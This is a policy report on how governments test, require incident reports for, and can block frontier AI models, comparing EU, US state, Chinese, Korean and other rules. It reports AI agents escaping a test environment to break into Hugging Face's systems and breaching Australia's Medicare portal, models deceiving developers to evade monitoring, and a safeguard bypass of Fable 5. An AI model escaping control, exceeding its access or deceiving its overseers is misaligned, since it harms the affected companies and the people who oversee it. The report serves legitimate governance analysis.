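Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2024, publishes guides to evaluating AI systems and testing them for weaknesses, but developers don't have to submit models to it. Stricter rules apply when the government buys AI. Under a guideline that Japan's Digital Agency issued in May 2025, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer and uses checklists when it buys generative AI and writes the contracts, whose terms suppliers must then meet. The guideline doesn't affect a developer that sells its model only to private companies, however dangerous the model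 may be. The checklists also mainly cover the risks of a ministry's own use, such as data leaks and unreliable answers.

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute (abbreviated CAISI, like the American centre) in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. The institute funds research and takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, but it has no power to make a developer provide a model. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the session of Parliament.

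Singapore's government chose a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. A separate voluntary programme, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, paired specialist testing firms with companies deploying generative AI. The pilot tested finished applications, so it was better suited to checking whether a hospital's AI tool made mistakes than whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

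India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 give the institute a role in research, testing and advice. Developers can decline to work with it, and it can't delay a release.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework, whereas the EU took three years to adopt the AI Act after proposing it. Companies were also sharing models with the government before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's release on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

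Government testers can also find problems that developers miss. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had no power to order the repair, but it didn't need that power because OpenAI wanted its product to be secure.

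The government's classified knowledge is another reason to involve it. Specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a filter that recognises dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could also be faster than creating a new industry of private assessors, and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. But this is an argument for government testers rather than for voluntary testing, because a law could give the same testers a right of access.

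Defenders of voluntary access can reply that compulsion would make companies less open. A developer may lend a version of its model without safeguards to a tester who will help fix it, but give only the legal minimum to one who might block the product. They are probably partly right, though compulsion doesn't have this effect in every industry. Bank supervisors can demand confidential records and restrict a bank's business, and bankers still discuss risks with them in detail.

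### The case against relying on it

Access depends on which companies choose to take part and which the government invites. In April 2024, about five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. The US agreements show that access has improved since then, but smaller companies complain about the August framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that critics warn the government may be deciding who gets a head start. Companies that officials didn't brief may have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

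Foreign developers are even harder to reach. CAISI tested models from China's DeepSeek in 2025 without needing an agreement, because anyone could download them. That also meant people could misuse the models before CAISI had tested them.

The time for testing is also short. The American maximum of 30 calendar days contains about 21 working days, and the EU's Code of Practice suggests that evaluators need at least 20 for most risks. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have left about ten working days.

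Secrecy makes it hard to know whether the tests are any good. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini reports. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, also criticised the hidden framework, because outsiders can't see the criteria or the reasons for a decision. Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them and attackers might learn from them. But this doesn't explain why they must also hide which companies take part or how they choose trusted partners.

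The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA has too much control because it helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would make the testing more credible while leaving it voluntary.

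The most serious objection to voluntary testing is that a company might not delay a release after a bad result. OpenAI had good reason to spend a day fixing two security flaws. A company would find it much harder to postpone its most important product for six months because government testers were worried about biological weapons, especially if a competitor was about to release something similar. Voluntary testing has a good record on problems that are quick to fix, but there is little public evidence about how it would work when a long delay is needed. A law could require developers to give testers access while keeping the tests secret, and some members of Congress have proposed making testing compulsory. Legislators would still have to decide whether testers could delay a release or only report what they found.

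## Checking what must be reported, to whom and how fast

Even careful testers miss things, and some accidents happen during the tests themselves. Governments then depend on the developer to tell them, because the records of what a model did are usually on the developer's computers. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts:

- a trigger, which is the event that the company must report
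- an addressee, which is the body that receives the report
- a deadline
- a consequence for a company that stays silent

A reporting duty is hard to enforce if any of its four parts is missing. In a mapping of twenty jurisdictions, half have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Only three of the provisions it identified set both a fixed period and a consequence. Two of those are EU rules about AI systems rather than frontier models, and the third applies to Brazilian courts. The sample excludes the United States, where the laws of three states now include all four parts.

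| Law or code | Trigger | Addressee | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As in the Act | 2 to 15 days | None of its own, but ignoring it weakens a company's claim to comply with the Act |
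| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | As in New York |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | None | None | None | None |

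In all three states, smaller frontier developers must report too, but only large ones face the fine. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### The EU's open-ended duty and the Code's deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible ways to correct them. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that results in a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

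A duty to report "without undue delay" does set some limit, since a provider that kept quiet about a death for six months would obviously be late. Schwab and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh in treating the phrase as a missing deadline. Their reason is that a company can't tell on which day it has broken the rule. It is much harder to say whether ten days is too long, and real disputes are more likely to be about ten days than six months.

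The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for the first report:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. A power cut has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because officials may still be able to limit the damage. After a death, it can take longer to find out whether the model was involved.

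The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must explain the chain of events, the root cause and what the company has done or recommends. A provider that hasn't signed the Code has only the Act's vague wording to go by, though the Commission would probably compare its timing with the Code's.

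### One definition in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
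- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last event can occur without harming anyone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the clause about deception therefore determines whether a developer has to report a danger before it does any damage. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody got hurt, this law would not require the developer to tell California. A signatory to the EU Code would have five days to tell the AI Office.

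New York and Illinois adopted the same four events but shortened the deadline. The sponsor's statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), presents the 72-hour rule as a key improvement on California's 15 days. When the deadline starts to run may matter as much as its length. Suppose engineers notice strange activity on 1 March 2027. By noon on 3 March they have good reason to believe that a model deceived them, and on 20 March an internal investigation confirms it.

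In Illinois, the report is due by noon on 6 March, because the 72 hours start when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief. California's 15 days start when the company "discovers" the incident, so the report is due on 18 March if that happened on 3 March. But the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would make the report due on 4 April.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is less clear about when the deadline starts. It gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has. A company might claim that it can choose the later date. But the sponsor's statement describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which suggests that the earlier date applies.

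The report California requires can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to find the root cause and may correct the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

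The public will learn little from incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws and instead publish yearly summaries that leave out company names. California's summaries begin on 1 January 2027, New York's on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's on 1 January 2029.

State officials may eventually designate an equivalent federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead. California might then receive no reports, because its law doesn't require the federal rule to include reporting to the state. New York requires developers to send the state a copy of any federal report at the same time as they file it. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

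### South Korea's missing channel

Companies covered by Article 32 of South Korea's AI Framework Act must monitor and respond to safety incidents, but neither the Act nor its Enforcement Decree requires them to tell the science ministry when one happens.

Schwab and colleagues found the country's only AI incident reporting provision in the 2026 AI Guidelines for the Financial Sector. Under the guidelines, financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor if an AI incident that could become a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. The guidelines are voluntary, with no fixed deadline and no consequence for failing to report. A bank might therefore report a problem with a model while the company that trained it reports nothing. In July 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice under the Framework Act that could fill part of this gap.

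### Summaries when nothing has gone wrong

Large developers in California must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An unreleased model might be writing the company's code or running its experiments, and outsiders would have no other regular source of information about it.

A developer in California can change the usual three-month schedule by telling the office in writing, but in New York the office has to agree. Illinois has a similar duty, and its clumsier wording also seems to require agreement. The Illinois duty starts on 1 January 2027, a year before developers there need a safety framework.

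The requirement to summarise "any" assessment is weak because a company that made no assessment during the quarter has nothing to summarise, unless it promised one in its own framework. California's officials must review incident reports from developers, but the law doesn't require them to review these summaries. They must keep the summaries confidential and limit access to staff who need the information.

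### Whistleblowers

If a company wrongly decides that an event isn't reportable, its employees may be the only people who know about it. California bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who raise concerns, or from using contracts to silence them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law on frontier models, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

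Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any who are accused in them. In court, an employee must show that speaking up probably contributed to being punished. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway.

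These rules cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a cover-up while repairing a server would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, so it is less useful when a company has done something dangerous but legal.

The Illinois General Assembly copied most of this and added the state's emergency management agency to the bodies an employee can report to. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, its clearest omission compared with the other two states' laws. New York's general labour law protects employees who disclose illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety, but it doesn't require AI companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

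The EU's AI Office has a confidential online tool for people who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. EU law also prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers, but many of the people who build frontier models work in California under American contracts. The South Korean and Japanese AI laws have no whistleblower rules of their own, and Britain has no frontier AI law.

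### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of an AI agent doing this to another company.

| Law or code | Was it reportable? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uncertain | AI Office and perhaps national authorities | Without undue delay |
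| EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed | Probably | AI Office | 5 days after OpenAI learned that its models were involved |
| California | Uncertain | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | No, not yet in force; uncertain for a similar event from 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | No, not yet in force; uncertain for a similar event from 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
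| South Korea | No separate incident report | None | None |
| US federal government, UK and Japan | No AI-specific duty on developers | None | None |

The intrusion is hard to fit into the EU AI Act's list of harms. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The Commission would have to argue that the intrusion seriously harmed property or, if the models reached personal data, that it infringed fundamental rights. OpenAI might reply that it was only doing research. That argument would be weak for a model already on the market, and Stan describes one of the two models as OpenAI's flagship. Recital 115 also mentions serious incidents that a model's *development* causes.

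The answer is easier under the Code, which has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. Breaking into another company's production systems fits that description well. But Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. If he was right, OpenAI told the public before it told EU officials. It may still have met the reporting deadline, which depends on when it learned that its models were involved.

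In California, the duty to report depends on the clause about deception. A model can break through a barrier without deceiving anybody, so OpenAI could argue that the clause doesn't apply. That argument would be much weaker if the models hid what they were doing from the company's monitoring. OpenAI could also point to the exception for evaluations, but that exception covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily a test of whether a model will deceive its developer.

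The state would still have to show materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that evades control and attacks a real company seems like good evidence, but it would count only if the danger could plausibly reach the statute's very high threshold for harm. If there was deception, the law probably required OpenAI to report to California, though a careful lawyer could defend either answer. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't check what OpenAI decided.

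Older laws could still apply to the intrusion. If someone's personal data leaked, EU data protection law could have required Hugging Face to notify a regulator within 72 hours. But that report would have come from Hugging Face, as the victim, and would have covered the data, not necessarily what the models did or whether they might do it again.

### The Medicare breach

The intrusion into Hugging Face became public within weeks. But when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, the Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026).

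Schwab and colleagues counted 45 Australian provisions across the four areas they studied, but only two concern incident reporting, and neither puts a binding duty on the developer. Australia's data breach rules apply to the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. OpenAI could have told the government earlier, but no Australian AI law set a deadline for doing so. The government is now planning legislation.

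Foreign reporting laws would not reliably have informed the Australian government of the breach. California's officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention other countries. The breach also might not have qualified as an incident under California's law, since nobody was hurt.

A deadline would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI noticed the breach. All the deadlines described above run from when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. A company that monitors its agents badly could therefore report an incident long after it happened without missing a deadline, although the EU also requires developers to keep track of serious incidents, which gives officials some basis for objecting to poor monitoring.

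### Near misses, repeated failures and smaller disasters

None of these laws expressly requires developers to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez and colleagues, 2026) points out that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. A near-collision between aircraft reveals the same fault as a collision, and the people involved survive and can describe what happened.

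The EU Code defines near misses but leaves the developer to judge how important they are and whether to tell anyone else. A near miss is most likely to reach the AI Office through an update to the developer's framework or Model Report, if the developer thinks the event seriously undermines its case that the model is safe. South Korea's financial guidelines are voluntary but stricter on this one point, because concern that an incident *may* occur is enough for a report.

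Reporting rules can also miss small incidents that share a cause. If the same flaw led an AI agent to corrupt a few records at each of 300 clinics, no single clinic would suffer serious harm, so perhaps nobody would file a report, although the pattern would worry any regulator who could see it. EU financial rules deal with this by adding up technology incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no such mechanism in the EU AI Act or California's law. They also found no provision for escalating an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible.

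The problem is worse when several companies' models fail in the same way. Each developer reports only on its own models, and Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for assembling a complete account across developers. California's yearly summaries will combine reports from different companies, but will cover only incidents that meet the law's narrow definition.

That definition can also exclude a disaster like the earlier example, in which a nerve agent kills 20 people. Nobody stole the weights, the developer didn't lose control, and the model deceived nobody, so the only remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that the risk had materialised even though the harm was below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the developer could argue, with some support from the text, that it had nothing to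 report. The EU Code, by contrast, can require a report after a single death.

New York's December 2025 version set an even higher threshold for critical harm, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it also covered some events that only showed an increased risk of such harm, which made its trigger broader in that respect.

### Would wider triggers bury the authorities?

The usual reply is that officials would receive too many reports to review properly. If a model handles 100 million tasks a day and does something suspicious in one task out of a million, a broad rule would produce 100 reports a day from that model alone. Most would be trivial, and a tired official might overlook a serious one. Developers would also over-report to avoid fines, and their engineers would spend time filling in forms instead of fixing problems.

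This is a good argument against requiring a separate 72-hour report for every odd event. Singer and colleagues consider how to sort incident information one of the main choices California still has to make, but they also argue that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A narrow trigger makes sorting easy, but the Hugging Face case shows how a very serious event might fall outside it.

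Other industries collect reports of minor incidents for a different purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened, says they do so to warn users, develop better practices and inform later rules. US aviation reporting includes limited immunity from enforcement, so that people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. India's AI Governance Guidelines similarly propose a national incident database that would carry no threat of penalties. The US state laws on frontier models offer no such immunity, so a developer that reports an incident may be giving the attorney general evidence that it broke its own framework.

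Legislators could keep the fast deadlines for serious events and ask for near misses in batches. The three states could use their existing quarterly summaries of internal risk for this. Developers could attach a list of near misses in a common format, grouped by cause, and officials could ask for details of the few that looked alarming. Officials would still need staff who could recognise the alarming cases, and companies would have to agree on what counts as a near miss.

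## Checking whether a model needs permission or can be blocked

Duties to test and report don't by themselves stop a dangerous release. Officials can do that only if the law lets them refuse or reverse it. Four legal tools could give them some control:

| Tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Bans an activity until an authority approves it | Approval of new medicines |
| Filing or registration | Makes a company give an authority information about a product | China's filing system for public AI services |
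| Export control | Makes a company get a licence before it sends goods or technical knowledge to foreigners | The US directive of June 2026 on two Anthropic models |
| Withdrawal order | Makes a company restrict a product or take it off the market | The European Commission's power over general-purpose models |

None of the EU, the United States, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom or Japan requires a licence to train or release a frontier model because of its dangerous capabilities. EU providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, but don't need approval to go ahead. Chinese officials review public AI services before launch, though mainly for content. US officials used an export law to take two models offline for almost three weeks.

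### China's filing system

Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials read this broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. The company sends its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the material and can put their own questions to the model.

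Legally, this is a filing. Article 23 covers licences separately and requires one only where another law does. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open a service to the public, so officials can delay a launch by asking for changes. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services. A company that builds a product on a model that has already completed the process needs only a lighter registration.

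China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 excludes research and internal use. A developer could therefore train a model with dangerous capabilities in biology and use it in its own laboratory without filing anything under the Measures. Once a service is public, the authorities can order the company to suspend it if the company commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a violation.

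The details of the assessment are in technical documents. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, from February 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
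- unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice

A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Chinese officials have numerical pass marks, which the EU and US state laws lack, but these measure what a model says rather than what it can do.

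The 2024 document says providers should be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it includes no test or threshold for any of these frontier risks. A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is officially a recommended standard, so its force comes from regulators who use it to review filings. Like the 2024 document, it focuses on training data and generated content.

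Some dangerous answers could still fail the content test. A question about making a bomb, for example, might come under terrorism. But a model passes by refusing the question, so a model that is extremely good at hacking could still get full marks.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. The article is binding, but it does not require developers to test a model or ask permission. No Chinese rule published in 2026 appears to add such a requirement for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers all three risks but remains guidance.

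### How an export law took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for trusted partners who defend computer systems and had fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees in the United States.

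Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The department relied on powers that it normally uses for goods such as advanced chips, and they worked as a block in four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control exports of technology as well as physical goods.
2. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
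3. The department can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.
4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could keep foreigners out only by shutting everyone out.

*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, an article in the trade publication Cyber Security News, gives the letter's terms. Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models, and faced criminal and civil penalties for proceeding without one. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about the risk that foreign military intelligence might use an export.

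The directive did not forbid Americans from using the models. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. An export control can't replace a safety law because it restricts technology based on who receives it and does little to prevent misuse at home.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal argument is over what the company exports when someone in another country types a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which are clearly technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

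The department could instead try to control dangerous answers. An answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. But the letter covered the models themselves, regardless of what users asked them.

The remaining reading, that giving someone access to the model counts as an export, is the broadest and the hardest to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The government could reply that access is enough for a foreign laboratory to copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the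 program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

The regulation that Lutnick cited also fit the letter poorly. It covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the letter applied to all foreigners. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which could draw on the published text, is more sceptical and has the better argument on remote access. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such access, which suggests its members doubted the existing rules covered it.

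In November 2026, the department issued a rule on remote access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule doesn't settle whether a conversation with a finished model is an export.

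### The dispute over Fable 5 and how it ended

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

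Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government published no technical evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

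In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure that the statute requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. A licensing law would normally settle these questions before anyone applied.

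On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 stayed restricted. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

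According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government thus obtained something like licence conditions from one company, although no statute lists them and no other developer has to meet them.

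No court decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could therefore try the same method again, with no precedent for or against it.

The threat of a block may be enough to make a developer limit a model's release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so at the government's request rather than under a published order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

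The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were one, so the models were gone within hours. The objection is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a letter to the developer could not disable the copies and the export rules have an exception for software that is already widely available.

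### California's shutdown requirement

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the finished model and any modified versions under its control. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers using the clusters for such models.

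An amendment limited the shutdown duty to versions under the developer's control, after developers of open models complained that they couldn't switch off copies on other people's computers. The change made the duty workable, but a shutdown would miss the copies that were hardest to control.

Under S.B. 1047, a developer would not have needed official approval to train or release a model. The shutdown requirement would only have ensured that stopping a model was technically possible. Another section would have banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk first, and the attorney general could then have asked a court to enforce the bill.

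Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned of a false sense of security and objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. It would have applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. His veto message didn't single out the shutdown requirement.

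CSIS nevertheless calls it one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and says none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan include it. The reason seems mostly political. Industry opposed the requirement, it went well beyond what EU negotiators had considered, and Newsom's expert group emphasised transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored S.B. 1047, then wrote S.B. 53 around disclosure. ZwillGen notes that the new bill also left out safety procedures before training and penalties based on the cost of computing power.

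Shutdown requirements also drew practical objections. Switching off a model that hospitals and power companies rely on could cause harm, and S.B. 1047 would have required developers to take that into account. Another objection was that a shutdown is technically unrealistic, but Anthropic weakened that claim in June 2026 when it disabled two hosted models worldwide in a single evening. It apologised to customers for the disruption.

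### The case for a licence

People who favour licensing argue that somebody outside the company should decide before release whether a model can be published, as happens with medicines and nuclear power stations, because some harms can't be undone. If a model helps someone spread a contagious pathogen, reporting the incident within 72 hours won't contain it, and a $1 million fine won't compensate the victims. Developers also can't recall a model's weights once they have published them.

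A licensing requirement could also help companies that want to be careful. A developer that delays a model for three months to improve its safeguards may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If both need approval, the careful company loses fewer customers by waiting.

AI companies have made versions of this argument themselves. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS. In June 2026, days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. If officials do nothing, a model stays off the market under a licensing law but can be released under a blocking power. A blocking power therefore burdens developers of harmless models less, but it works only if officials notice a dangerous model in time.

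The Fable 5 dispute showed that the US government will block a model when it is worried enough, so the choice may be between a block with published rules and one without them. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch models on and off. Some members of Congress have introduced bills to block dangerous releases. A statute could require officials to disclose their evidence, set a deadline for a decision and give the company a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic had in writing when it received the letter.

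### The case against, and some replies

A licensing authority needs a test that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones, but no such test has general support. Suppose officials review 50 models, one of which is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous model nine times out of ten and wrongly fails one safe model in ten. They would probably block the dangerous model, but also about five safe ones. Blocking those five might be justified to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent a few minor software flaws.

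The government and Anthropic couldn't agree on how serious a single bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on how much it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily someone could find it. The companies that a licence would restrict are drafting this scale. It might make future arguments more orderly, but officials would still have to choose the score at which a model comes off the market.

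Supporters can answer that regulators rarely start with perfect tests. Regulators could begin with a few dangers that specialists know how to measure, and block a model only when the evidence is strong. This is a fair argument for a narrow power to block models, but a less convincing one for full licensing, because an inconclusive test would then keep a model off the market.

Critics also worry that licensing would protect the companies that are already ahead. A firm with thousands of employees can pay lawyers and evaluators and wait six months for approval, while a start-up might run out of money. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting models well below the frontier, as existing laws do, but a new competitor would lose the exemption just as it began to catch up. Public funding for testing would lower a start-up's costs but would not shorten the wait.

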